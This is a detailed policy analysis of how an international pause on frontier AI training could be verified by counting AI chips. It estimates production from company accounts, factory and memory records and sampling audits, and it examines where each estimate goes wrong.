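A site too small for satellites to find reliably could break a limit of 10²⁵ within a month or so. If the limit is 10²⁴ or 10²⁵, a search from outside cannot make up for an incomplete inventory, so the records of who bought the chips have to be good. At 10²⁷, a search could make up for much of what the inventory misses, as long as nobody hides a site near the top of the range.

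The figure of 10,000 is less well supported than its frequent use here might suggest. It rests on one open analysis, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program for recognising data centres. The program found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. The largest of those four was 3.2 megawatts, so the test gives little evidence about sites between that size and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge the reliance on a single study and add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also concede that the range for concealed sites is even more uncertain.

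### Random errors and omissions

Two counts can have the same error on paper and differ greatly in how useful they are to a cheater. Imagine that the whole stock is in 10,000 sites with 2,000 H100e each, and that inspectors miscount each site by about 1%, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The typical error is 20 at each site. Because the errors mostly cancel out, the typical error in the total is only about 2,000:

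20 × √10,000 = 2,000

That is 0.01% of the stock. If every owner instead left out 1% on purpose, the errors would no longer cancel, and the count would miss 200,000 H100e. A government that arranged the omissions could gather those chips into one cluster.

Repeating a count reduces random error but does not add chips that the method misses every time. For example, Epoch AI's researchers map large data centres using satellite images, building permits and other local legal documents, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Koopmanschap and Barten say the mapped sites held about 15% of the world's AI computing power, because the researchers were looking only for large ones. They could check every image again and still not find a cluster in an ordinary office building.

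A correct total can hide an omission too. If a count includes 300,000 H100e that owners have already scrapped and leaves out a secret cluster of 300,000, the two errors cancel. That cluster alone would be enough for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. An inventory must therefore be correct for each owner and each site.

The largest sites need particular care because even a small percentage error there can miss many chips. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* puts Colossus 2, in Memphis, at 1.11 million H100e. A declaration 1% too low for that site would omit about 11,000 H100e, nearly four times as many as a 100-day training run of 10²⁵ FLOP requires. The problem is growing, as Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The locations of these sites are well known, though, so inspectors can visit and count the chips.

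### Is a fair chance of detection enough?

All of this assumes that a halt needs near-certainty that no forbidden run is possible. One could object that laws rarely need such certainty. Tax inspectors do not audit everybody, and most people pay because they might be caught and the penalty would hurt. By this reasoning, a government that faces a fair chance of discovery will not cheat, even if the inventory has gaps big enough for a forbidden run.

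The argument is easy to put into numbers. Let G be what a government expects to gain from a successful secret run, L what it would lose if others discovered it, and p the chance of discovery. Cheating pays only if (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L, so deterrence works when

p > G ÷ (G + L)

If a violator would lose nine times as much from discovery as it would gain from success, a 10% chance of discovery is enough to remove the expected gain. The penalty could well be severe, since Scher and colleagues would allow action to disrupt a forbidden project if sanctions fail.

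The risk of exposure also makes it less attractive for a cheater to use fewer chips and run them for longer. Suppose a secret site has a 5% chance of being exposed each month, through a whistleblower, a suspicious power bill or a spy. Its risk is about 15% over 100 days and 46% over a year. Spreading the chips across more sites also raises the risk. If 18 sites each had a 5% monthly chance of exposure, independently of one another, the chance that at least one would be exposed within 100 days would be about 95%. Small sites are harder to notice, and if the monthly chance for each were 1%, the figure would be 45%.

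The hardest term to estimate is G, the value a government places on success. A government that believed the first superintelligent system would give it lasting power over its rivals might value success at nine times the penalty, and deterring it would take a 90% chance of discovery. A government that expected such a system to escape its control would see little to gain and need little deterrence. The required accuracy therefore depends on what leaders believe about AI, which inspectors cannot measure.

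The deterrence argument is much more convincing for high training limits than for low ones. Discovery deters best if it comes before the run is finished, because afterwards the owner can copy the model's weights and hide them anywhere. A site of 10,000 H100e would need only three days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which leaves almost no time to notice and respond. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the same site would need more than nine months.

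A government that keeps its promise also wants to know that its rivals are keeping theirs, and a 50% chance of catching a violation may not be enough to persuade it to stay in the agreement. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests differed only on how many inspections each country would allow on its territory every year. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered two or three. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer left underground tests legal. If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book arguing for a halt, attributes this exemption to the difficulty of detecting underground tests. Parties to a halt could similarly set a limit high enough for their count to verify compliance, but they would have to accept every training run below it.

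## Estimating production from company accounts

Most chip designers don't publish how many AI chips they sell. Companies listed on a stock exchange do publish their revenue, though, and journalists and analysts report roughly what the chips cost. One division then gives the number sold:

chips sold = revenue from those chips ÷ average price

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers apply this method to each company. The method works best for Nvidia and less well for AMD and Google. For Amazon and Huawei, the researchers have to rely on other evidence.

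### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue every quarter and divides it into networking equipment and "compute", which is mainly AI chips and the servers around them. Compute revenue was $11.3 billion in the year to January 2023, $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025, and $111 billion in the nine months after that. Epoch AI subtracts the 1% to 5% of compute revenue that comes from software and cloud services.

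The researchers then divide the rest among chip models. Nvidia doesn't publish a regular breakdown, but its executives give strong hints when they present quarterly results. For February to April 2025, they said Blackwell chips provided nearly 70% of compute revenue. Sales of the H20, the slower chip for China, were $4.6 billion, or about 13%, which puts the total at about $35 billion. Subtracting 3% for software and cloud services leaves $34 billion. The table shows a simplified calculation for that quarter, using the middle of each of Epoch AI's price ranges.

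| Chip | Revenue | Price | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | $23.8 billion | $37,200 | 640,000 | 1,620,000 |
| H20 | $4.6 billion | $11,400 | 404,000 | 60,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $5.6 billion | $25,600 | 219,000 | 219,000 |
| Total | $34.0 billion | | 1,263,000 | 1,899,000 |

Nearly a third of the chips were H20s, but they provided only 3% of the computing power. Each Blackwell chip counts here as 2.53 H100e, more than the 2.27 of a standalone B200, because Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips in GB200 and GB300 systems that run about 10% faster. Epoch AI publishes the full model's results by calendar quarter. They are 521,000 Blackwell chips for January to March and 651,000 for April to June, so the simplified figure is about right.

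Most of the uncertainty comes from the price. Nvidia has no public price list, and it usually sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72 that also contain other processors, cables and switches. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimates that a GB200 rack costs $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU. The bank HSBC estimates $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. Some of that money counts as networking revenue, and when another company assembles the rack, some of it never reaches Nvidia. Epoch AI uses $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU, which it calls a "somewhat unprincipled" widening of a narrower range. This price range implies that Nvidia sold between 567,000 and 721,000 Blackwell chips in the quarter.

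To combine the price with the other uncertain inputs, a simulation picks a random value for each from its range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. Epoch AI reports the middle result as its best estimate and the middle 90% of results as its confidence interval. For Blackwell sales from January to March 2025, that interval is 444,000 to 609,000 chips.

The interval is only as reliable as the input ranges used to calculate it. If the assumed price is 10% too high, the estimate will be too low in every quarter, and adding up more quarters won't cancel the error.

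### Comparing the model with Nvidia's own totals

Jensen Huang's sales figures gave outsiders a rare chance to check the model. Huang said Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China through October 2025. The model estimates 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs.

The total number of chips is only 2% below Huang's. Computing power is further off, because the model has too many of the slower chips and too few of the faster ones. It misses about 460,000 Blackwell chips:

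460,000 × 2.53 ≈ 1.16 million H100e

That is four times the number of H100s needed for a 100-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP. The 300,000 extra Hopper chips offset part of it, leaving the model about 860,000 H100e (7%) short.

Epoch AI points out that rounding doesn't explain the gap between the model's Blackwell estimate and Huang's figure of 6 million. Huang counted individual silicon dies, and each Blackwell package contains two. Counted his way, the model's estimate is about 5 million. Even adding up the top of the 90% interval for every quarter gives only 2.97 million packages, or 5.94 million dies.

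The assumed prices may be too high. The model attributes about $100 billion of revenue to Blackwell, or about $33,000 per chip if Nvidia sold 3 million. That is at the bottom of Epoch AI's range for the GB200 and below its range for the more expensive GB300. Nvidia may also have sold more standalone B200s and B100s than the model assumes. These chips are cheaper and slower, so the gap in computing power would be smaller than the gap in chips suggests. If all the missing chips were standalone B200s, the computing gap would be 1.04 million H100e. Finally, the model may count some Blackwell revenue as Hopper revenue.

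The better result for Hopper is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI's *Changelog* reports that in January 2026 the researchers found a bug that had made their program use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than they intended. Fixing the bug raised the estimate of H100s and H200s above Nvidia's disclosed figure, so they raised their price assumptions, and the total barely changed. Using the disclosed figure was sensible, but because it helped to set the prices, it can't also test them independently, and the Blackwell comparison is the fairer test.

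### Google's TPUs and the cost of their parts

Google doesn't report what it pays for TPUs, but Broadcom, which supplies them, reports its revenue from AI chips. That was about $20 billion in its 2025 financial year. Broadcom's executives said that about 65% of it, or $13 billion, came from custom AI chips and the rest from networking equipment. Epoch AI estimates that Google accounted for around 90% of the custom chip revenue, so Google spent roughly $12 billion.

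There is no market price to divide that by, because Google was the only buyer. Epoch AI's researchers instead estimate what a TPU costs to make by adding up the processor silicon, the memory, the packaging that joins them, and the circuit board, power parts and testing. They then add Broadcom's profit. If the margin is the share of the price that Broadcom keeps after production costs, then

price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

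A TPU v7 costs about $5,000 to make. Google would pay Broadcom $10,000 for it if Broadcom's margin were 50%, and about $14,300 if it were 65%. Broadcom doesn't publish the margin, so the researchers infer it from remarks by its chief executive, Hock Tan, and from analysts' estimates. Their best guess for the v7's price is $12,000. Two other reports put it at $12,000 and $13,000, but one research firm says $8,000. At that price, the same money would buy 50% more chips than at $12,000.

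The researchers also have to guess which TPUs Google was buying in each quarter. They rely heavily on conversations with experts for this, and it has a large effect on the result:

| $1 billion spent on | Price per chip | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | $2,700 | 370,000 | 74,000 |
| TPU v6e | $4,100 | 244,000 | 226,000 |
| TPU v7 | $12,000 | 83,000 | 194,000 |

Spending $1 billion on Google's TPU v6e instead of the v5e buys a third fewer chips but three times the computing power. In January 2026 Epoch AI revised its model after experts said that Google switches to new generations faster than the model assumed. The estimated number of TPUs rose by 5%, and their estimated computing power rose by 36%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the revised total as almost 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, with an interval of 3.1 million to 4.5 million. A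 36% revision to a total of that size is about a million H100e.

Estimating chip production from Broadcom's accounts is becoming harder as the company gains customers. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that it has begun shipping a chip for OpenAI. Its shipments of TPUs for Anthropic and custom chips for Meta are also growing, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Broadcom expects $21.7 billion of AI chip revenue in one quarter, more than in all of 2025. If two-thirds of that is for custom chips, an error of five percentage points in Google's share would be about $700 million. At the v7's estimated price, that would buy 60,000 chips, or about 140,000 H100e.

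### AMD and Amazon

AMD sells its Instinct chips to outside customers, but it reports their revenue together with that of its ordinary server processors. Epoch AI estimates that Instinct chips provided 25% to 40% of AMD's data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2025, or $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion. If all of that revenue had come from MI300X chips sold at $10,000 to $15,000 each, AMD could have sold from 53,000 to 130,000 chips.

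Amazon makes its Trainium chips for its own data centres and rents out their computing power, so its accounts don't show any sales of the chips. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), an early version of Epoch AI's method, bases its estimate on data centres instead. Satellite images and statements from Amazon suggested that two sites built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, would have about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips by January 2026. The document estimates that this was about half of all Trainium2 chips and puts the total at 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 million to 3 million.

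In February 2026 Amazon disclosed that it had just over 1.4 million chips. The estimate had been too high by about 1.1 million chips, or about 740,000 H100 equivalents, and the real number was well below the estimated range.

Both steps had contributed to the error. Epoch AI now puts the two sites at about 1 million chips at the end of 2025. That is nearly three-quarters of Amazon's total, a much larger share than the researchers had assumed. Yet when they recalculated with new figures for the sites and their share, the result was still 1.9 million. The bank Morgan Stanley came much closer in early 2025. It used the packaging capacity that TSMC had reserved for Amazon to forecast that TSMC would make 1.1 million to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that year. You and colleagues thought that forecast was too low.

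Even Amazon's own number is imprecise. Amazon said the chips had "landed", which could mean they were running or had only arrived, and it gave the figure five weeks after the end of the year. Epoch AI suggests an error of about 10%, or 94,000 H100e, which is more than three times what a 100-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP requires.

### Huawei and Cambricon

Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei and combines other analysts' estimates. SemiAnalysis projected that Huawei would make 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025: 152,000 of the 910B and 653,000 of the faster 910C. Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000 in total.

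Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 mostly follows SemiAnalysis, because SemiAnalysis provides much more detail than the others. At Epoch AI's conversion rates, the SemiAnalysis figure equals about 550,000 H100e and Bernstein's about 390,000. The Commerce Department's figure equals at most 150,000, assuming every chip was a 910C. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 450,000 to 620,000, which excludes both lower estimates. In a note in its data, Epoch AI cautions against taking the ranges for Huawei too literally.

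The Commerce Department's figure may be lower because it counted only chips made entirely in China. Until recently, Huawei used processor silicon from TSMC and imported memory. The gap would matter in a negotiation. If China declared that it made 400,000 Ascend chips in 2025, an American official who trusted the Commerce Department's figure would find the number higher than expected, while one who trusted SemiAnalysis would think China had left out half the chips.

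Cambricon is much smaller, but it publishes the number of chips it makes and sells. Its annual report gives 117,436 units sold in 2025 across all its products. Epoch AI estimates from the revenue of Cambricon's small chips for other devices that they made up about 7,200 of these units, which leaves about 110,000 AI chips. This estimate doesn't depend on the price of a Siyuan 590, so it has much less room for error than the estimates for the other companies.

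### The world total and how fast it is growing

In January 2026 Epoch AI announced a world total of more than 15 million H100e. In May it estimated that about 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025. The January data were incomplete for the last quarter of 2025, including Nvidia's sales only up to 26 October and Broadcom's only up to 2 November. Between January and May, Epoch AI also raised its TPU estimate and lowered its Trainium2 estimate.

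Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 20.2 million is most likely in H100e rather than physical chips, because Epoch AI uses H100e for the world total when it says that Google's 5 million H100e were roughly 25% of it. The size of the figure alone doesn't settle the unit. The quarterly figures that Epoch AI published in late January add up to 20.7 million physical chips and 18.1 million H100e, and later additions and corrections would bring both totals to around 20 million.

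The two totals are close by coincidence, because millions of old TPUs, each counted as a fifth of an H100, offset the Blackwell chips, which count as two and a half. The totals are already diverging, because the roughly 800,000 TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 averaged 2.5 H100e each.

Growth has slowed since the first rush to buy H100s. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Emberson's factor of 3.3 a year is an average that includes the 2023 surge. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between chip generations. Nvidia had not recorded any revenue from its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

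A rough calculation can bring the total up to date. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100e, or 65.5% of the total, so all the companies together shipped about 4.5 million. Growth of 2.5-fold a year is about 26% a quarter. At that rate, the next three quarters would add 5.7 million, 7.1 million and 9.0 million:

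20 + 5.7 + 7.1 + 9.0 ≈ 42 million H100e by the end of September 2026

Epoch AI also reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Applied to the roughly 16 million sold by September 2025, that growth gives nearly the same total, about 42 million. If growth had slowed to twofold a year, the total would be 39 million. If growth continues at 2.5-fold a year, the total will pass 50 million by the end of December 2026.

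According to Epoch AI, most individual estimates, such as one company's sales of one chip in one quarter, have a 90% interval that runs from about two-thirds of the estimate to 1.5 times it. For a stock of 42 million, that would mean 28 million to 63 million. The range for the total is probably narrower, since Nvidia makes most of the chips and its numbers are the best known. But an interval covers only the kinds of error the researchers thought of, and the real totals for Blackwell and Trainium2 both fell outside the published ranges.

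### What the totals leave out

Epoch AI's total still includes retired chips, but they account for little of its computing power. The chips in its data from 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100e, so even if all of them have been retired, removing them would lower the total for the end of 2025 by only 8%. These chips are a larger share of the physical count, at 3.2 million or about 15%, and inspectors would need to know what had happened to each one.

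Epoch AI notes that these estimates also leave out finished chips that Nvidia and others have not yet sold. Cambricon, which publishes both production and sales figures, made about 10,000 more chips than it sold in 2025. A halt would have to cover unsold chips, because a government could take them from a warehouse without any sale appearing in the accounts.

Many chips that appear as sold are not yet running. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers for someone else. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months after delivery, and by late 2025 this had fallen to weeks. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025 if the whole delay between sale and operation is one quarter, and only 12 million if it is two. Inspectors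 who counted only running machines would therefore miss 4 million to 8 million H100e in boxes, factories and unfinished data centres.

Epoch AI does not track smaller chip designers. It also left Amazon's new Trainium3 out of its 2025 figures for lack of evidence, although Morgan Stanley had forecast that TSMC would make about 180,000 of these chips that year.

### What these estimates can do for a halt

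The four errors and disagreements in the table below are each larger than 290,000 H100e, which is enough to reach the loosest proposed limit, 10²⁷ FLOP, in 100 days.

| Estimate | Error or disagreement | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell, to October 2025 | 460,000 chips too low | 1.16 million |
| Google TPUs | Raised by 36% | About 1 million |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.1 million chips too high | 740,000 |
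| Huawei Ascend, 2025 | 200,000 or 805,000 chips | At least 400,000 |

The problem gets worse as the stock grows. A run of that size needed 1.4% of the chips at the end of 2025 but only 0.7% of a stock of 42 million, so the percentage error in a count has to be half as large to give the same protection.

Company accounts could still expose a very incomplete set of declarations. If all parties together had declared 10 million H100e for the end of 2025, about half the estimated total, no reasonable choice of prices would explain the difference, but a declared total of 18 million could be honest. Unlike a search for chips, an estimate from accounts doesn't depend on knowing the final buyer. A smuggled Nvidia chip is still in the total, because Nvidia sold it to someone first.

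Investigators working under a treaty could get much better numbers by asking the makers. Nvidia knows how many chips it has shipped, and a single slide from Huang was enough to correct the public estimate by more than a million H100e. Cambricon already publishes its unit sales, which shows that such disclosure is commercially feasible. If every designer had to report its sales by model and quarter, investigators could use the accounts to check those reports.

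Figures for February to April 2025 show that such a test could catch a large undercount but miss a smaller one. Nvidia's Blackwell revenue that quarter was about $23.8 billion, and the simplified calculation gives 640,000 chips. If Nvidia had reported only 500,000, the average price would have been $47,600, well above Epoch AI's range, and investigators would have had good reason to ask for invoices. A report of 600,000 would have put the average at $39,700, which looks normal. The missing 40,000 chips would equal about 100,000 H100e, enough for three runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, each lasting 100 days.

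The test is weaker for Google and Amazon, which design chips largely for their own data centres, so there is no market price to compare with the reported numbers. Huawei does not publish its Ascend revenue, so China's rivals would have to rely on evidence from the factories or accept Huawei's word.

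## Counting chips where they are made

Counts based on factory evidence start from physical objects instead of revenue. Every leading AI accelerator goes through the same few production steps, and a handful of companies handle most of that production.

### From wafer to server

An AI chip begins on a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. A factory prints dozens of identical circuits on the wafer and cuts them apart into dies, the pieces that do the arithmetic. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. TSMC then uses a process called CoWoS to mount dies and memory side by side on a densely wired base, forming a package.

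| Step | Main companies | What their records can show |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | TSMC | Wafers made for each customer, and which dies work |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Stacks shipped to each customer |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Which dies and memory went into each package |
| Final test | TSMC and specialist test firms | Which packages passed |
| Server assembly | Dell, HPE, Supermicro, Lenovo and others | Which chips are in each server, and who bought it |

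Most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process. Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run it. A secret rival plant is unlikely for now. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a factory for frontier chips is too large and complex to build secretly, though simpler chips would be easier to make in secret.

### Turning parts into chips

Anyone who knows how many wafers a factory made can estimate the number of chips:

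chips = wafers × dies per wafer × share of dies that work ÷ dies per chip × share of packages that work

Memory gives a second estimate:

chips = memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip × share of packages that work

A Blackwell chip has two large dies and eight memory stacks. Suppose TSMC made 10,000 wafers of Blackwell dies, with about 60 dies on each. If 70% of the dies work and 95% of the packages survive assembly, the result is:

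10,000 × 60 × 0.70 ÷ 2 × 0.95 ≈ 200,000 chips

That is about 450,000 H100e. The weak point of the estimate is the yield, the share of dies that work. Epoch AI puts typical yields at 50% to 85% in the methodology for its chip component data, so the same wafers could produce between 143,000 and 242,000 chips.

The memory count can narrow this down. TSMC would start 210,000 packages and need 1.68 million memory stacks at a 70% yield, but only 1.2 million stacks at 50%. An investigator who knew how many stacks went into these packages could work out the yield without asking TSMC.

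Epoch AI's own model works backwards from sales estimates built from company accounts. It calculates the parts needed to make the chips sold and compares the result with estimates of world supply. It therefore doesn't provide an independent count, but it can be checked against other analysts' figures. For Nvidia in 2024, Epoch AI calculates 187,000 packaging wafers and JP Morgan estimates 192,000. The gap is wider for Google's TPUs in 2025, where Epoch AI calculates 81,000 and JP Morgan estimates 96,000. JP Morgan's TPU figure covers all of Broadcom's orders, so it may include chips for Meta. If the difference were all TPUs, Google's output would be almost a fifth higher than the sales model implies.

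### Chips that are finished but not sold

Factories make the parts well before a sale appears in the accounts. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the logic wafers about ten weeks before the sale and starts packaging about eight weeks before. The rough projection from company accounts suggests sales of about 9 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, ten weeks of output, or about 7 million H100e, would be between finished wafer and sale on the day a halt began.

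Some finished chips stay in stock much longer. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites. Earlier that year, US export restrictions had left it with H20s that it could not sell to China, and it wrote off $1.9 billion of them. Companies record stock at what it cost to make, so Epoch AI divides the write-off by the production cost of an H20 and gets 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which agrees with separate reports. The two stocks total about 800,000 H100e, although Nvidia may have sold some of the H20s later.

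### Where a count of parts goes wrong

Outsiders can't reliably estimate AI chip production from the number of logic wafers TSMC makes, because most of the wafers become other products. By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used only about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic wafers for AI chips in 2025. Apple alone probably used more of the newest kind than all four did for AI chips. TSMC made about 3.4 million advanced wafers that year, so misjudging AI's share by one percentage point would put the count off by 34,000 wafers. At the rates in the Blackwell example, that many wafers would make almost 700,000 chips, or about 1.6 million H100e.

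Packaging and memory are better places to count, since the same four companies used about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity and 90% of the world's HBM by value. But the remaining 13% of CoWoS capacity was about 84,000 wafers, enough for more than a million chips at 15 per wafer. Epoch AI warns that this remainder includes other designers' chips, idle capacity and errors in the model.

Estimating the number of chips from memory also requires knowing which chips the memory went into. An H200 has 76% more memory than an H100 for the same computing power, so the memory in 100 H200s would equip 176 H100s. Nvidia reports sales of the two together, and Epoch AI had to infer the mix from scattered news reports and company statements. A wrong guess about the mix changes the count substantially.

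A factory could also hide working chips by reporting them as scrap. When packaging fails, the factory discards the dies and memory in the package. Suppose 97% of Nvidia's packages worked but the factory recorded only 95% as working. The false scrap would be about 2% of output, or more than 460,000 H100e in 2026, when Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million. Inspectors would therefore need to see the broken parts and watch them being destroyed.

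### What the manufacturers already know

Manufacturers could supply much more than sales totals. TSMC knows its yields. SC Magazine's *Detecting and Reducing Counterfeit Chips* explains that many complex processors have an electronic chip ID, a permanent number stored in the die that a tester can read. The industry standard SEMI E142 provides a format for recording how a system is assembled. Huntley, of the software company PDF Solutions, describes how it can be used to trace a part from the wafer to the finished circuit board.

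With such records, investigators could match each working die to a package, a storage shelf or a scrap bin. Nobody would have to assume a yield, so the Blackwell example would no longer have a range of 100,000 chips. Better modelling cannot remove this kind of uncertainty. Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis, for example, differ by 4% to 13% on how many three-nanometre wafers TSMC shipped in each quarter of 2025, and TSMC could settle the question from its shipping log.

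The remaining errors would come from lost or false records. Not all chips have electronic IDs, and Onto Innovation, which sells equipment and software to chip factories, points out that a part can become untraceable whenever it changes form and someone fails to record the labels.

Several proposals rely on these records. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie suggest a "census" of existing chips based on makers' records. They expect it to reach very high coverage fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies hold most of the chips and export rules already require these companies to keep records. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip designers, distributors and server companies. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers an agreement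 under which governments would give an international organisation the unique identifiers of all advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them.

A factory's records can have the right number of chips but the wrong customer. TSMC made dies that ended up with Huawei after another company, Sophgo, placed the order. TSMC's wafer count would have included those dies, but under the wrong name. The United States responded in January 2025 by requiring chip factories to investigate their customers more thoroughly, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. Factories must also pass some designers' information to the US Commerce Department, according to the law firm WSGR. Governments can therefore already obtain such data, though sharing it with a rival government would be a much bigger step.

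### Reading the records without copying them

Manufacturers have good commercial reasons to refuse to share their records. Yields reveal what a chip costs to make. Orders reveal a customer's plans, and TSMC's customers include Nvidia, AMD and Google, which compete with one another. A government might also worry that a rival would use the records to find weak points in its supply chain. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that verification without enough restraint could expose sensitive information.

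Inspectors can check the records without taking them away. The draft by Scher and colleagues would give inspectors supervised access to training data and code on site, with a log of what they see and protection against copying. The same rules could work in a chip factory. Inspectors could check whether wafers, finished chips, scrap and stock add up, then report only that result and the number of finished chips, so that yields and prices stay in the factory.

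The draft would also let international inspectors check samples of sales data instead of complete records. Aarne and Petrie give the arithmetic for finding tampered chips by random sampling, and it applies equally to false records. If inspectors check one record in 1,000 and 1,000 records are false, the chance of picking at least one false record is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 5,000 false records, the chance is over 99%. On the first day, a company could give inspectors a digital fingerprint of the complete list, a short code that would change if anyone later altered an entry. The inspectors could then ask for individual entries without holding the list.

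Sampling cannot find a chip that was never on the list, so someone also has to count what leaves the factory. The 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed inspections of former missile factories for thirteen years. Inspectors could watch the gates around the clock, and weigh or sometimes X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Chips are far smaller, and their appearance reveals little about what they can do, so inspectors would probably have to count them on the packaging and test lines instead of at the gates.

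Access to TSMC raises a diplomatic problem too, because most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues point to an existing solution from nuclear inspections. Taiwan is outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### China's factories and foreign parts

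Huawei has used parts from a much more complicated supply chain. Its main domestic chip manufacturer is SMIC, which cannot match TSMC's most advanced processes. Huawei also obtained roughly $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through Sophgo. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign memory stacks before US restrictions took effect at the end of 2024.

Estimates of world memory supply showed signs of this stockpiling. Epoch AI could not attribute 36% of the HBM supplied in the last quarter of 2024 to the four American designers, and the unattributed share fell to 15% in the next quarter. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung had exported about 7 million stacks to Chinese companies in December 2024 alone. A count of parts can therefore reveal a large stockpile even when its location is unknown.

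Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (September 2026) estimates how many chips the stockpile could still supply. Each stack holds 16 gigabytes. The report assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stacks and that 80% of its packages work:

13 million × 16 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 133 million gigabytes in working chips

Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 used about 97 million gigabytes, based on 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128. The remaining 36 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. That number would fall to 150,000 if Huawei had received 70% of the stacks, and rise to 410,000 if it had received 90%. Each ten-point change in the assumed share changes the estimate by about 100,000 H100e. Samsung's shipping records could show how many stacks it sold to China, but not how many reached Huawei.

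Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e. That is less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's output, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of the estimates. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* also estimates about 4% for 2026, assuming Huawei makes 2 million chips. This small share still matters for a halt, because 880,000 H100e is three times what a 100-day training run of 10²⁷ FLOP requires.

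A count based on HBM would miss half of those 1.5 million chips. They are Ascend 950PRs, which probably use a slower and more widely available type of memory. Scher and colleagues suggest recognising today's AI chips partly by their large amounts of HBM, so their test would need to change to cover these chips.

The expected production for 2026 also shows how far a count would have to rely on Chinese records:

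| Chips expected in 2026 | Number | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Probably Chinese, not HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Foreign suppliers' records could help check the count of 910Cs, many of which also contain TSMC dies. The quantity of smuggled memory is harder to establish. Epoch AI infers it from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls the result highly speculative.

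The 990,000 chips with Chinese memory equal about 500,000 H100e. The main records of these chips would come from SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and XMC, the packaging firms and Huawei. Hiding 6% of these chips would be enough for a 100-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, while a run of 10²⁷ would take 58%. Fairly large errors in Chinese records would therefore be tolerable under the highest proposed limit, but not under a limit that would stop today's frontier training.

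Comparing companies' records works best when the companies are under different governments. To hide Nvidia chips, someone would have to make matching changes to records in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, though Beijing might regard all three as one side. China's government has influence over every company in its domestic supply chain. Aarne and Petrie warn that governments may be able to make companies falsify records, and an audit that only compares records would miss false ones that match.

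Foreign records will also cover less of China's output as the old stock runs out. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's HBM capacity to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Outside estimates are especially weak when capacity grows this fast. Epoch AI assumes that each year's capacity figure is the level reached in December, and that turning a memory wafer into a finished chip takes five months. Together, these assumptions cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM by three quarters.

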